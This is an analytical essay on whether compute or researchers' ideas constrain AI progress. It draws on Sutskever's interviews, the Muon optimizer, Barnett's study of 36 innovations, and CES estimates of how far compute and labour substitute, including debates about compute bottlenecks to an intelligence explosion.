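Patel asked how SSI would know which of, say, 50 ideas was the next transformer without the compute of its rivals. Sutskever replied that SSI had raised $3 billion. Other companies raise more, he said, but they spend much of it on serving users, and they need engineers, salespeople and researchers to work on product features. He said this makes the difference in what is left for research much smaller.

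Patel replied that public estimates put OpenAI's spending on experiments alone at $5 billion to $6 billion a year, more than SSI's total funding. That figure already excludes the cost of serving users, so Sutskever's first deduction doesn't apply to it. Sutskever then argued that the big labs split their compute among many lines of work.

If SSI spent its $3 billion evenly over three years and put four-fifths of it into compute, it would have $800 million a year for compute, about an eleventh of the $9 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on research and development compute in 2025. SSI could then give ten ideas $80 million each, while OpenAI's average would be $30 million across the 300 or so projects on Chen's list. But OpenAI doesn't divide its compute equally, and a favoured project with 5 percent of its budget would have $450 million.

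SSI could still afford to check its ideas. Testing all 50 of Patel's hypothetical ideas on models with 100 billion parameters, at $2.7 million a run, would cost $135 million. But SSI could not afford many runs at the size of GPT-4.5, whose final training cost somewhere between $130 million and $1.2 billion. Its budget would be enough to find a good method, but not to keep up with rivals who copied that method to train bigger models.

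Sutskever has an obvious interest in saying that a lab with $3 billion can compete. But he said something similar in 2023, when he was OpenAI's chief scientist and had far more compute. When Patel asked him which ideas he couldn't try on current machines, Sutskever said that "hardware is just not an issue". He also named good ideas and insights as the bottleneck that AI might help researchers with. A chief scientist presumably waits less for chips than most of his colleagues, so his experience may not have been typical.

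### Are new ideas overrated?

Sutskever's answer in the 2023 interview chapter titled "New ideas are overrated" was milder than the title, which seems to contradict the argument that good ideas are the binding constraint. He said that coming up with whole new ideas is a modest part of the work, and that understanding the results and the existing ideas matters more. A researcher runs a network, gets behaviour that is hard to explain, and has to work out what is happening and which experiment to run next. Sutskever called AlexNet's success on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, "a new understanding of very old things".

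The two interviews are consistent if good ideas usually come from understanding. In that case, a lab would be short of understanding. Researchers gain it by running experiments and studying the results, so more compute could help produce ideas as well as test them.

John McCarthy held that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs, and in 1976 he doubted that a billion times more computing power would be enough. The history of neural networks partly supports him, because people had the networks and the training method for decades before they realised what large ones could do. But that realisation was about size, and it would have been very hard to demonstrate on the computers of 1976. Moravec could fairly say that his side of the argument predicted it better.

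Patel asked Sutskever what would have happened if he, Geoffrey Hinton (his doctoral supervisor) and a few other pioneers had never been born. Sutskever guessed that deep learning would have arrived perhaps a year later, and at most a modest number of years later. Graphics chips were improving anyway, and each improvement made it easier for somebody to stumble on the same result. If he was right, the most important idea in modern AI was scarce only briefly once the hardware existed. Discoveries of that kind depend on compute even when each one takes only two chips. Sutskever was only guessing, and he had reason to be modest about his own role, but his answer counts against the view that a few rare minds determine how fast AI research advances.

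### What research taste can do

Sutskever described his taste as a sense of how AI ought to be. He looks for beauty, simplicity and correct inspiration from the brain. The artificial neuron is a good idea by this standard because the brain has a great many neurons, so they are probably essential, whereas the brain's folds probably are not. He becomes more confident in an idea when it has all these qualities.

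When an experiment fails, the idea may be wrong or the code may have a bug, and the result alone often doesn't show which. Sutskever said that a strong belief in how things have to be gives a researcher a reason to keep debugging. The same belief could also keep someone working on a wrong idea for years. Other people can't tell good taste from stubbornness until the results come in, and they mostly hear about the cases that ended well.

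In June 2026, an OpenAI employee who posts under the name roon claimed that skill can yield 10,000 times more progress per unit of compute. If so, skill can make more difference than eight years of growth in OpenAI's computing capacity, which has tripled each year.

Choosing better among experiments cannot easily produce a factor of 10,000. If one idea in twenty works and all the successes are equally valuable, a researcher who never picks a bad one gets twenty times as much from each test as someone who picks at random. For the gain to reach 10,000, only one idea in 10,000 could work, and the researcher would always have to find it.

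A skilled researcher can also make each test cheaper. If one researcher learns as much from a $270 run as a colleague learns from a $2.7 million run, the first gets 10,000 times as much from each chip. Nobody can do this for every question, since some effects appear only in large models. The ratio also depends on who the researcher is compared with, because any success is infinitely better than discovering nothing. A 10,000-fold gain is believable for particular experiments, but there is little reason to think that a whole lab could get that much more from its compute by hiring better people.

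### Muon

Muon, a recent optimizer, was first developed on a very small budget and was later used to train some of the largest open models. An optimizer is the rule for changing a model's parameters after each batch of text, and most labs had used one called AdamW for years. Muon came out of the Modded NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

Many of a model's parameters sit in large grids of numbers called matrices. At each step, training produces another matrix, M, which holds a running average of the changes that would reduce the loss. Any such matrix can be written as

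M = U Σ Vᵀ

where U and V describe a set of directions and Σ holds the strength of the change in each. A few directions often dominate. Muon sets all the strengths to about one, which leaves O = U Vᵀ, and updates the parameters W by

new W = W − η × O

where η is the learning rate. The model then learns in many directions at once and not mainly in the few strongest. Computing U and V exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates O with five rounds of matrix multiplication.

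Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) reported in *Muon* that their optimizer learned over 30 percent more from the same data. It improved the speedrun record by a factor of 1.35, and they used it to match the largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, with $175 of compute. According to an essay by varunneal, refinements to Muon and other changes have since cut the record from 45 minutes to about 2.2 minutes. The essay quotes Keller Jordan, who led the work, on new optimizers: "I only trust speedruns." In a speedrun, anyone can improve the method that a newcomer has to beat, so a weak comparison doesn't last long.

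The original version did not scale well. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, a report from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, found that its advantage shrank in larger models trained on more text. Some parameters kept growing until they may have exceeded the range in which the chips could store them precisely. The typical size of an update also depended on the shape of the matrix: for one with A rows and B columns, it was

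1 ÷ √max(A, B)

A matrix with 1,000 rows and columns therefore got updates of about 0.032, and one with 10,000 got 0.01, so the largest matrices learned too slowly. The team rescaled the updates to cancel this effect and added weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step and was already standard in AdamW.

After these repairs, Muon needed about 52 percent of the compute that AdamW needed for the same performance, a multiplier of about 1.9. Moonshot then used it to train a model with 16 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for any one token, on 5.7 trillion tokens. By the earlier rule of thumb, that run would cost about $230,000, more than a thousand times as much as the $175 run. But the team was able to show the benefit of weight decay with much smaller runs, which trained models with 800 million parameters on 100 billion tokens for roughly $1,100 a run.

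How much Muon saves is still uncertain. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers* (2025) compares ten carefully tuned optimizers on models of 100 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Muon and similar methods did best, but their speed-up over AdamW fell as models grew, to only 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. Earlier claims were too high partly because AdamW had been poorly tuned. Changing only the learning rate of one commonly used version made it up to twice as fast on a small model, a gain as large as those reported by the inventors of new optimizers.

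Evidence from larger models suggests that the advantage persists. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), Muon matched or beat AdamW on models with 30 billion and 72 billion parameters, in runs of up to about 5 × 10^22 operations. It also kept improving with larger batches of text at each step, whereas AdamW did not. NVIDIA says the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-5, two of the leading open models, also used Muon.

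Muon is therefore good evidence that people can discover a useful method with very little compute. It is weaker evidence that compute was unimportant, because the version its inventors first published would have worked less well than expected in a large model, and a lab with more chips found and fixed the problem.

### The price of thirty-six innovations

One optimizer could be an exception. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looked at 36 innovations in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. He took them from the published designs of two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and their predecessors. For each, he estimated how much compute the experiments in the original paper had used.

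Half of them would have been possible with no more operations than it took to train GPT-2. Half would also have been possible on eight H100 chips. By Barnett's estimates, 18 of the 36 used less than 10^21 operations, which costs about $2,200 at the earlier prices. The table gives six of the 36, three from the cheaper half and three from the dearer half, with the same conversion into dollars:

| Innovation | What it does | Year | Operations | Cost at $2 per chip-hour |
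|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into tokens | 2015 | 9.0 × 10^18 | $20 |
| Transformer | Basic network design | 2017 | 4.0 × 10^19 | $90 |
| FlashAttention | Speeds up a central calculation | 2022 | 6.2 × 10^20 | $1,400 |
| Grouped-query attention | Saves memory when a model runs | 2023 | 1.9 × 10^21 | $4,300 |
| DeepSeekMoE | Uses only part of the network for each token | 2024 | 1.2 × 10^23 | $270,000 |
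| Multi-token prediction | Trains a model to predict several tokens at once | 2024 | 3.9 × 10^23 | $870,000 |

Some innovations in the low half still needed many chips. Nine of the 36 used a negligible number of operations because they made existing calculations more efficient without changing the answer, so nobody had to train a whole model to check them. But the developers of one of these nine, a method for dividing training among chips, used hardware equal to about 480 H100s. A limit of eight chips would have prevented this work, even if a limit on operations allowed it.

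The costs are also rising quickly. Excluding innovations that needed negligible compute, Barnett found that the number of operations used for each innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, while computing performance per dollar grew only 1.3-fold. Seven of the eight innovations from 2024 used compute worth about $150,000 or more. If the trend continued to 2028, the typical innovation would take 10^24 operations, or about $2.2 million at the earlier prices. A small university group couldn't pay that, but a lab with $3 billion could pay it hundreds of times.

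Researchers may be using more compute simply because they have more. Barnett found that experiments used more operations where more hardware was available, and he thought researchers with less would run smaller experiments and stop them sooner. The rising figures could therefore mean either that new ideas need larger tests or that labs with plenty of chips no longer look for smaller ones.

### The ideas that nobody remembers

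Barnett's list contains only successes, and AlexNet, the transformer and Muon are successes too. Nobody keeps a similar list of ideas that looked as good on eight chips and then failed in a large model. Barnett acknowledged this, and pointed out that his figures leave out failed experiments, early exploration and most of the later work that showed the innovations worked at scale.

A list of successes can be misleading. Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas on small budgets and 20 on large budgets, and ten from each group work in large models. Anyone studying the 20 successes would find, as Barnett did, that half were discovered on small budgets. But the success rate was 1 percent for ideas tested on small budgets and 50 percent for those tested on large ones. Those rates can't be calculated from the list because it leaves out the 1,000 failures.

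Small tests might still be cheaper per success. If each small test cost $2,200 and each large one $2.7 million, the ten successes from small tests would have cost $2.2 million in total and the ten from large tests $54 million. The small tests lose this advantage if researchers then have to try all 1,000 ideas in a large model to find the ten that still work, which would cost $2.7 billion. So the cost of discovery depends mostly on how well small tests and taste can narrow down the ideas before the large tests begin.

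The comparison of optimizers provides rare evidence of ideas that prove less useful than first reported. The optimizers' inventors had claimed speed-ups of 1.4 to 2 times, but after fair tuning even the best was only 1.1 times faster at 1.2 billion parameters. If that is typical, published small-scale results greatly exaggerate the supply of good ideas. This supports both sides of the dispute, because ideas that hold up are rarer than the literature suggests, as Sutskever would expect, but labs also need more compute to identify them.

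Another gap in Barnett's study is that it covers only open models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic run far larger experiments and don't publish most of what they find. They may have made some innovations that no small group could have discovered.

### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

Economists have studied the supply of ideas outside AI. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from an equation that many models of long-run growth share:

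growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

Research productivity here means the percentage improvement that each researcher produces in a year. If 1,000 researchers improve a technology by 35 percent a year, and 18,000 researchers are later needed to sustain the same rate, research productivity has fallen to an eighteenth of its earlier level.

That is roughly what happened with computer chips. Under Moore's Law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They also found that research effort rose substantially and research productivity fell sharply in other industries, products and firms.

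This result is partly evidence against the view that ideas are the limit, though people sometimes cite it as proof of that view. The chip industry kept getting its doublings because it could keep spending more on them, so money did buy ideas. The blog Nintil similarly describes the result as a rising cost for the same yearly progress. An 18-fold increase over about 45 years is between 6 and 7 percent a year, and AI labs have been increasing their budgets much faster than that.

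Falling productivity is also compatible with a shortage of compute. If the lab with 200 ideas and room for 100 tests has used up the easy discoveries, so that one idea in forty works instead of one in twenty, it gets two or three improvements a quarter instead of five, and each researcher produces half as much. Compute is still the binding constraint, even though good ideas have become harder to find, because doubling the lab's compute would double its improvements, while another hundred ideas of the same quality would go untested.

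Productivity per researcher would also fall if a lab hired ten times as many people without adding chips, because they would spend their time waiting for computing power. It would fall further if the new people all thought alike. When Patel asked Sutskever how much a lab would gain from having many copies of him, Sutskever expected diminishing returns, because a lab needs people who think differently from one another. This is a reason to doubt that hiring can fix a shortage of ideas, but it applies much less to a lab that can hire people with unusual views.

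Bloom and colleagues' equation counts all research effort as one input, so it can't separate these cases. Telling them apart requires knowing how much more a lab would discover if it added only researchers or only chips.

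## How far researchers and compute can replace each other

Labs can often use compute in place of researchers' time, or the reverse. A researcher can spend a week designing a test that needs less compute, and a lab with spare chips can run three versions of an experiment instead of paying a researcher to work out beforehand which is best. Whether compute or ideas limit research is therefore partly a question of degree. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If compute becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to researchers, a lab that wants the most research for its money will use about σ percent more compute per researcher.

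At σ = 0, the lab needs both inputs in fixed proportions. The earlier lab with 200 ideas and room for 100 tests was an example, because 100 more ideas of the same quality did not help it. Economists call two inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

### A formula for research effort

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula for combining the two:

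F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is effective research effort, K is research compute and L is labour. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labour. Economists call this a production function with constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, because σ stays the same however much of each input a lab has. At σ = 1 the formula would require dividing by zero, but as σ approaches 1 it approaches a simpler one, the Cobb-Douglas function:

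F = K^γ × L^(1−γ)

Doubling both inputs doubles F in either version. But progress may rise by less than effort, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. Whitfill and Wu allow for this by raising F to a power of at most 1, and they include a separate term for ideas getting harder to find.

Suppose compute and labour have equal weights and both start at 1. The lab then hires until it has ten times the labour, with no more compute. At σ = 0.5 both exponents inside the brackets are −1, so F = 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 10), or about 1.8. The table gives research effort, as a multiple of its starting level, for other elasticities and larger increases:

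| Elasticity σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | no ceiling |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |
| 0.833 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If σ is below 1, a fixed amount of compute puts a ceiling on research effort, though that ceiling may be high. A lab with σ = 0.833 would hardly notice it after a tenfold increase in labour. If labour and compute have equal weights, the same numbers apply to a lab that adds compute but not staff, so a lab with unlimited money for chips but a fixed supply of good researchers would also face a ceiling.

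Which input a lab is short of today depends on the weight as well as the elasticity. Sholto Douglas's guess that ten times the compute would make Gemini research five times faster fits a Cobb-Douglas function with a weight of 0.7 on compute. A function with σ = 0.5 and a weight of 0.9 fits almost as well, giving a 5.3-fold increase. But ten times the labour would double research effort under the first function and raise it by only 10 percent under the second. A hundred times the compute would raise effort 25-fold under the first and ninefold under the second. So even an accurate answer to Patel's question would not be enough to determine the elasticity.

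Lab budgets offer one way to estimate the weight on compute. If a lab spends its money as productively as possible, a 1 percent increase in compute raises research effort by a percentage equal to compute's share of spending. Ho and Whitfill (2025) use this rule in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an article for Epoch AI, to estimate the weight at about two-thirds, close to the exponent of 0.7 that Douglas's guess implies. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the rule assumes that labs already divide their money well. Anyone who thinks that labs buy too many chips when money is easy to raise would reject that assumption.

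### Four labs and two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how labs responded to prices. Computation became much cheaper between 2014 and 2024, while researchers' pay did not fall in the same way. If labs spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, compute and researchers would seem to be substitutes. If labs kept roughly the same amount of compute per researcher and spent a falling share on it, the two would seem to be complements.

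The equation they estimated follows from the CES formula and the assumption that each lab keeps its costs as low as possible:

ln(K ÷ L) = σ × ln(w ÷ r) + constant

Here ln is the natural logarithm, w is the cost of an employee and r is the price of compute. The estimate of σ is the slope of the best-fit line. If σ = 1, a tenfold rise in the cost of an employee relative to compute goes with a tenfold rise in compute per employee, so compute's share of the budget stays the same.

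The data contain 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Eleven of the observations are for DeepMind. Whitfill and Wu took chip rental prices and training compute from Epoch AI's databases, and headcounts from PitchBook, a business data company. They took pay figures from the financial statements of DeepMind and OpenAI where they could, and otherwise from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites. The headcounts include all staff, from researchers to salespeople, which doesn't distort the results if the mix of staff stayed constant. Whitfill and Wu allowed for permanent differences between the companies, and assumed that AI had done none of the research labour.

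This gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would make researchers and compute easy to substitute. But the equation takes no account of the size of the models. A thousand chip-hours could pay for a test near the frontier in 2016 and only a tiny one in 2024. So Whitfill and Wu tried a second version in which the input is the number of frontier experiments a lab could run:

E = x × K ÷ T

T is the compute the lab used to train its models that year, and x is an allowance for what researchers can learn from smaller tests. If they can extrapolate reliably from runs a thousandth of the full size, x is 1,000. Putting E in place of K in the production function adds a term to the equation:

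ln(K ÷ L) = σ × ln(w ÷ r) + (1 − σ) × ln T + constant

The estimate of σ then fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more frontier experiments. The two versions disagreed in every check that Whitfill and Wu made:

| Data or method | σ with compute as the input | σ with frontier experiments as the input |
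|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate changes in labour costs | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1 and 2.58 is above it. With a standard error of about 0.1, the lower estimate is also consistent with a Cobb-Douglas function, which has an elasticity of 1. The rental price of chips probably understates how fast research compute became cheaper. If better methods also halve an experiment's compute needs every eight months, the price of an experiment falls much faster than the price of a chip-hour. Labs would then have faced a larger price change, and the same shift towards compute would imply a lower elasticity.

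### The research compute that nobody measured

A more serious problem is that the data do not include research compute. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company in every year, so research compute (K) is always a third of training compute (T).

In the second version, this makes the number of frontier experiments x ÷ 3 for every lab in every year. Putting T ÷ 3 into the left side of the equation gives

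ln T − ln 3 − ln L = σ × ln(w ÷ r) + (1 − σ) × ln T + constant

Training compute is now on both sides of the equation and research compute no longer appears, so the equation only compares headcount with training compute and prices. If headcount was weakly related to prices after accounting for training compute, the estimate will be near zero, regardless of which experiments the labs ran.

A low estimate was almost inevitable, as an example with round numbers shows. Suppose a lab's training compute grows 10,000-fold while the price of each operation falls to a tenth relative to pay. One frontier experiment then costs a thousand times as much relative to a researcher. Whitfill and Wu assumed that a lab's number of frontier experiments stays constant. If it does, and the lab's staff grows tenfold, the lab has a tenth as many experiments per employee. A tenfold response to a thousandfold price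 change implies an elasticity of one-third. To produce an elasticity of 1, a lab that started with 50 employees would have had to grow to 50,000. But if the lab had instead cut its frontier experiments to a hundredth of their earlier number, the same tenfold growth in staff would imply an elasticity of 1.

They acknowledged this in a footnote, warning that "the frontier experiments estimate could be badly wrong" if the ratio of research to training compute changed a lot over time. They also noted that if the simpler version were right, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed its answer. The change is only weak evidence for the second version, though, because their measure of research compute is just training compute divided by three. Adding training compute would probably have changed the answer even if the simpler version were correct.

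The ratio matters only if it changes. Using one-third when the true figure was always nine would leave both estimates the same. Later evidence suggests that the ratio does change. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI's other research and development took nine times as much compute as its final training runs in 2024. Epoch AI judges that GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5 for final training but more to develop overall, which implies that the ratio then rose at OpenAI.

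The estimate of 2.58 has the same weakness, because it measures how training compute per employee rose as chips became cheaper. Labs also trained bigger models in those years because scaling laws had convinced them it would work and investors were willing to pay. The estimate attributes all of the growth to prices, so it could easily be much too high.

Both estimates also treat all labour as equal. A high elasticity would mean that more employees of the usual kind could make up for a shortage of chips. It would be little help in judging whether a lab could replace the few people who have unusual ideas, which is the shortage Sutskever has in mind. Whitfill and Wu co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites them only for the possibility that research labour and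 experimental compute are strong complements.

### Can better thinking replace large experiments?

Most of the debate about σ concerns AI systems that could do research themselves. They might supply a huge amount of labour without any new chips, so people want to know how soon a shortage of compute would hold them back. The same arguments apply to a lab that can hire as many people as it likes.

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that compute would soon become the limit. It acknowledges that nobody has a good estimate of σ for AI research, and cites an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. At that elasticity, unlimited labour in the earlier example could raise research effort only about fivefold. The article also notes that, of the software fields it considers, AI has had the fastest growth in experimental compute and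 the fastest software progress, each threefold to fourfold a year. This is weak evidence that compute drives the progress, because leading labs' staff also grew twofold to threefold a year, according to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected. Compute, staff and software progress would all rise together if investors' money paid for all of them.

Tom Davidson replied in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a note for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. He distrusts the comparison with manufacturing, where estimates of how easily labour and capital replace each other come from data in which their ratio typically varies only about twofold. Applying those estimates to a thousandfold increase in labour is a very long extrapolation. He adds that estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps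 because firms need time to reorganise around whatever has become plentiful.

His main argument is that researchers can get far more out of each unit of compute than factory workers can get out of a machine. They can run smaller experiments, design them better and stop them early. If a lab could recognise half of its 100 tests as failures after a fifth of the planned training, the 100 tests would use only as much compute as 60 full ones, and the lab could run two-thirds more tests with the same compute. Careful work on scaling can save even more, as in the earlier example where about $30,000 of small runs could spare a lab a $2.7 million test.

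Savings like these have limits, since a lab that already stops every bad run at the right moment can't save any more that way. Davidson accepts that compute may eventually hold research back, but he finds a ceiling below ten times the present speed implausible and thinks σ probably lies between 0.833 and 1. (He states the range using a related parameter, (σ − 1) ÷ σ, which runs from −0.2 to 0.) He bases this partly on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour, so it is an informed guess.

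The benchmark *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) has since measured how much compute better thinking can save, though only in small experiments. It gave AI models and human experts eight research problems. The model or expert chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI coding agent ran every experiment. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100 chip, or about $80 of compute. At least two experts tried each problem, and the best of their attempts became the baseline. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached comparable scores with 2.3 times less compute on average (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

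This is direct evidence that choosing experiments well can replace compute. However, Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback, and the $2.7 million run considered earlier costs more than 30,000 times as much as one of their attempts. Their multiplier also measures time on a single chip. Buying more chips mostly lets a lab run more experiments in each round, while a researcher who learns more from each result can reach the answer in fewer rounds, so extra chips and better-chosen experiments are not fully interchangeable even when they use the same number of chip-hours.

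One objection to Davidson is that algorithmic progress depends on the number of experiments near the size of the largest models. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given experiment, but labs use them to train more capable models, so experiments at the frontier still need a lot of compute. Davidson replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from experiments at ever smaller fractions of the full size. He adds that over the previous ten years the largest training runs had grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. The world could therefore run far fewer experiments of that size, yet algorithmic progress had not slowed.

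This is a strong argument against the view that the world's total number of frontier experiments sets the pace of progress, but it is less convincing for a single leading lab. A lab that raises its budget a hundredfold can train models a hundred times larger and still run as many tests at a thousandth of full size as before. If progress came mainly from labs like that, it could have continued even though most other researchers could no longer run such tests.

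Erdil (2025) responded in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, written for Epoch AI, that most important software innovations take experimental compute to discover and seem to work only at large scale. If so, researchers could not find them just by thinking carefully about small models. Erdil called these arguments "not very strong" and gave about a 10 percent chance that, within the next decade, algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months while compute no more than doubled.

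Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives his view some historical support. A team at the University of Chicago's XLab reviewed past work and ran small tests. The team found that labs could not have developed the largest algorithmic advances in small models and then scaled them up, because both development and validation took a lot of compute. This seems to contradict Barnett's finding that half of 36 innovations needed no more than eight H100 chips, but he left out most of the later validation at scale and gave a minor efficiency gain the same weight as the transformer. Most innovations may well take little compute to find, while the few most valuable ones take a lot to confirm.

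If that is right, σ varies with the kind of research. Researchers can replace a lot of compute when they are sorting through ideas whose effects appear in small models, but very little when the effects appear only near full size. Davidson uses a similar point to support his own position. He expects labs to shift towards research that makes the best use of plentiful labour, such as improving the software around existing models. That would raise the elasticity for research as a whole, unless the kinds of progress that need large runs are indispensable.

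### What a randomised trial could settle

It is hard to estimate σ from labs' past choices, because labs give compute to the projects they expect to succeed. The same problem arises with AI agents. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compares repeated runs by AI coding agents with fixed budgets. Runs that used more of their compute scored higher, with a rank correlation of 0.55 (on a scale from −1 to 1) over 312 runs, holding the agent and model constant. But an agent may keep going because its search is going well, so the extra compute may be a result of success rather than its cause.

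Ho and Whitfill therefore propose giving researchers compute budgets at random. Cunningham and colleagues would like labs to randomise both labour and compute between teams, though they recognise this would be expensive. A simple design would have four groups of teams: one with the usual resources, one with more compute, one with more researchers and one with more of both.

The experimenters would need the fourth group to identify the elasticity. Compute and researchers are complements if raising both achieves more than the product of the separate gains, and substitutes if it achieves less. Under a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights, ten times as much of either input raises research effort 3.2-fold, and ten times as much of both raises it tenfold, which equals the product, 3.2 × 3.2. At σ = 0.5, raising both still gives a tenfold gain, but each input alone gives 1.8, so the product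 is only 3.3. At σ = 2.58, the product is about 21. This comparison works whatever the weights are, so the experimenters would not need to know in advance which input was scarcer.

The increases would have to be large to distinguish a high σ from a low one. Doubling one input raises effort 1.47-fold at σ = 2.58 and 1.33-fold at σ = 0.5. A team that normally finds five improvements in 100 tests would be expected to find about 7.3 at the higher σ and 6.7 at the lower, but luck alone would typically move its count by two or three. With ten times as much of one input, the team would find about 23 or 9, a difference that a handful of teams could show. Cunningham and colleagues propose a cheaper method, which is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. Because doubling an input has such similar effects at both values, the answers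 would probably leave σ very uncertain, though they could still be a useful guide to which input is scarcer now.

A lab can't easily give a randomly chosen team ten times as many good researchers, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest experimenting with AI labour instead, which a lab can increase by running more agents. *RSIGym* (2026) describes an environment where this kind of trial is fairly easy. An AI research agent has to divide a fixed budget between generating data, training models and evaluating them. Experimenters can change the budget while keeping the rest of the task the same, which would measure the return to compute for that agent on that task. Adding copies of one model may bring the diminishing returns that Sutskever expected from copies of himself.

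Even a trial with human researchers could understate the value of extra compute, because teams in the same company share what they learn, and a discovery by a team with more compute could help the others. A trial lasting one quarter would also miss the large gains that Davidson expects from reorganising research around a new balance of people and compute.

Ho and Whitfill also propose scaling experiments, which would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs keep working in large ones. A lab could randomly sample ideas that passed or failed its small tests and try them all at full size. Including the failures would show how often small tests reject methods that work only in large models, the main point on which Davidson and Erdil disagree. Only a lab with enough compute for frontier training runs could do this, and it would have to use some of that compute on ideas it expected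 to fail.

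## The argument that abundant money weakens experimental discipline

Some critics of the big labs think that extra compute can harm research, because researchers who can afford nearly any experiment choose and interpret their experiments less carefully. In the economists' formula for research effort, by contrast, extra compute may achieve nothing but never does harm.

These critics worry about experimental discipline, which means choosing experiments for what they can teach and running them with fair comparisons, controls and rules for stopping. The researcher who tested easy-to-hard training showed discipline by running an ablation and repeating each version.

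Proponents of this argument blame slack, the management researchers' term for resources beyond what an organisation needs for its present work. A lab can be rich and still have no slack. A lab with 50 ideas that can run 100 tests has slack, but one that spends ten times as much and has 2,000 ideas for 1,000 tests does not. OpenAI was spending billions of dollars a year on research compute when Mark Chen described turning projects away. Researchers who have to compete for chips have some reason to choose their experiments carefully, however rich their employer is. But a favoured team may have plenty of slack even in a lab that is short of compute.

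### How plentiful money could do harm

When runs are cheap, researchers may test worse ideas. In *Less is More*, a study of American companies, Almeida, Hsu and Li (2013) explain why a firm that is short of money might get more from each dollar: it "only invests in its most promising projects". A firm with more money also funds weaker projects. This lowers the average quality, but it still makes sense as long as each extra project is worth more than it costs. Weak projects do harm if they interfere with strong ones. For example, a researcher who has time to study ten results a week but runs forty experiments will skim most of them and may miss an important result.

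Plentiful compute also makes it tempting to put many changes into one large run without testing them separately. If a lab adds five changes at once and effective compute rises by 11 percent, one change might have raised it by 25 percent while each of the other four lowered it by 3 percent (1.25 × 0.97⁴ ≈ 1.11). The lab would see an overall gain and keep all five changes, including the four it ought to drop.

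To find the bad changes, the lab could run the model five more times, leaving out a different change each time. At $27,000 a run, this would cost $135,000, and dropping the four bad changes would be worth about $14 million on a $100 million final run. But if the effects appeared only in $2.7 million runs, the five ablations would cost $13.5 million, almost as much as they would save. Labs can therefore have good reasons to bundle changes, especially if they can afford only one large run.

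In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, the AI researcher Jason Wei describes his work on deep research, an OpenAI agent that searches the web and writes reports. He had made many decisions without testing them, and later spent a month ablating them one by one, learning which kinds of trial-and-error training work well. He doesn't blame money for the untested decisions, which anyone in a hurry might have made. He could check them afterwards only because he had time and compute to spare, so in his case spare resources made experimental discipline possible.

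A lab with money to spare may also stop checking whether its comparisons are fair. The management scholars Nohria and Gulati (1997) argue that abundant spare resources foster complacency and lax controls. In an AI lab, this could mean that nobody checks whether the inventor of a new method tuned the old one equally well. A manager who can fund only one of two projects has more reason to check how each was tested.

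Managers may prefer the predictable return from scaling to uncertain research, as Sutskever suggested when he called scaling a low-risk way to invest. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles to test how well AI handles unfamiliar problems, complained on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024 that language models had "sucked the oxygen out of the room" and were taking resources that could have gone to everything else. In 2015 or 2016, he said, a thousand times fewer people worked on AI, yet progress was faster because they explored more directions. He thought OpenAI had delayed human-level AI by perhaps five to ten years, partly by setting off the rush into language models and partly by ending the open publication of leading research.

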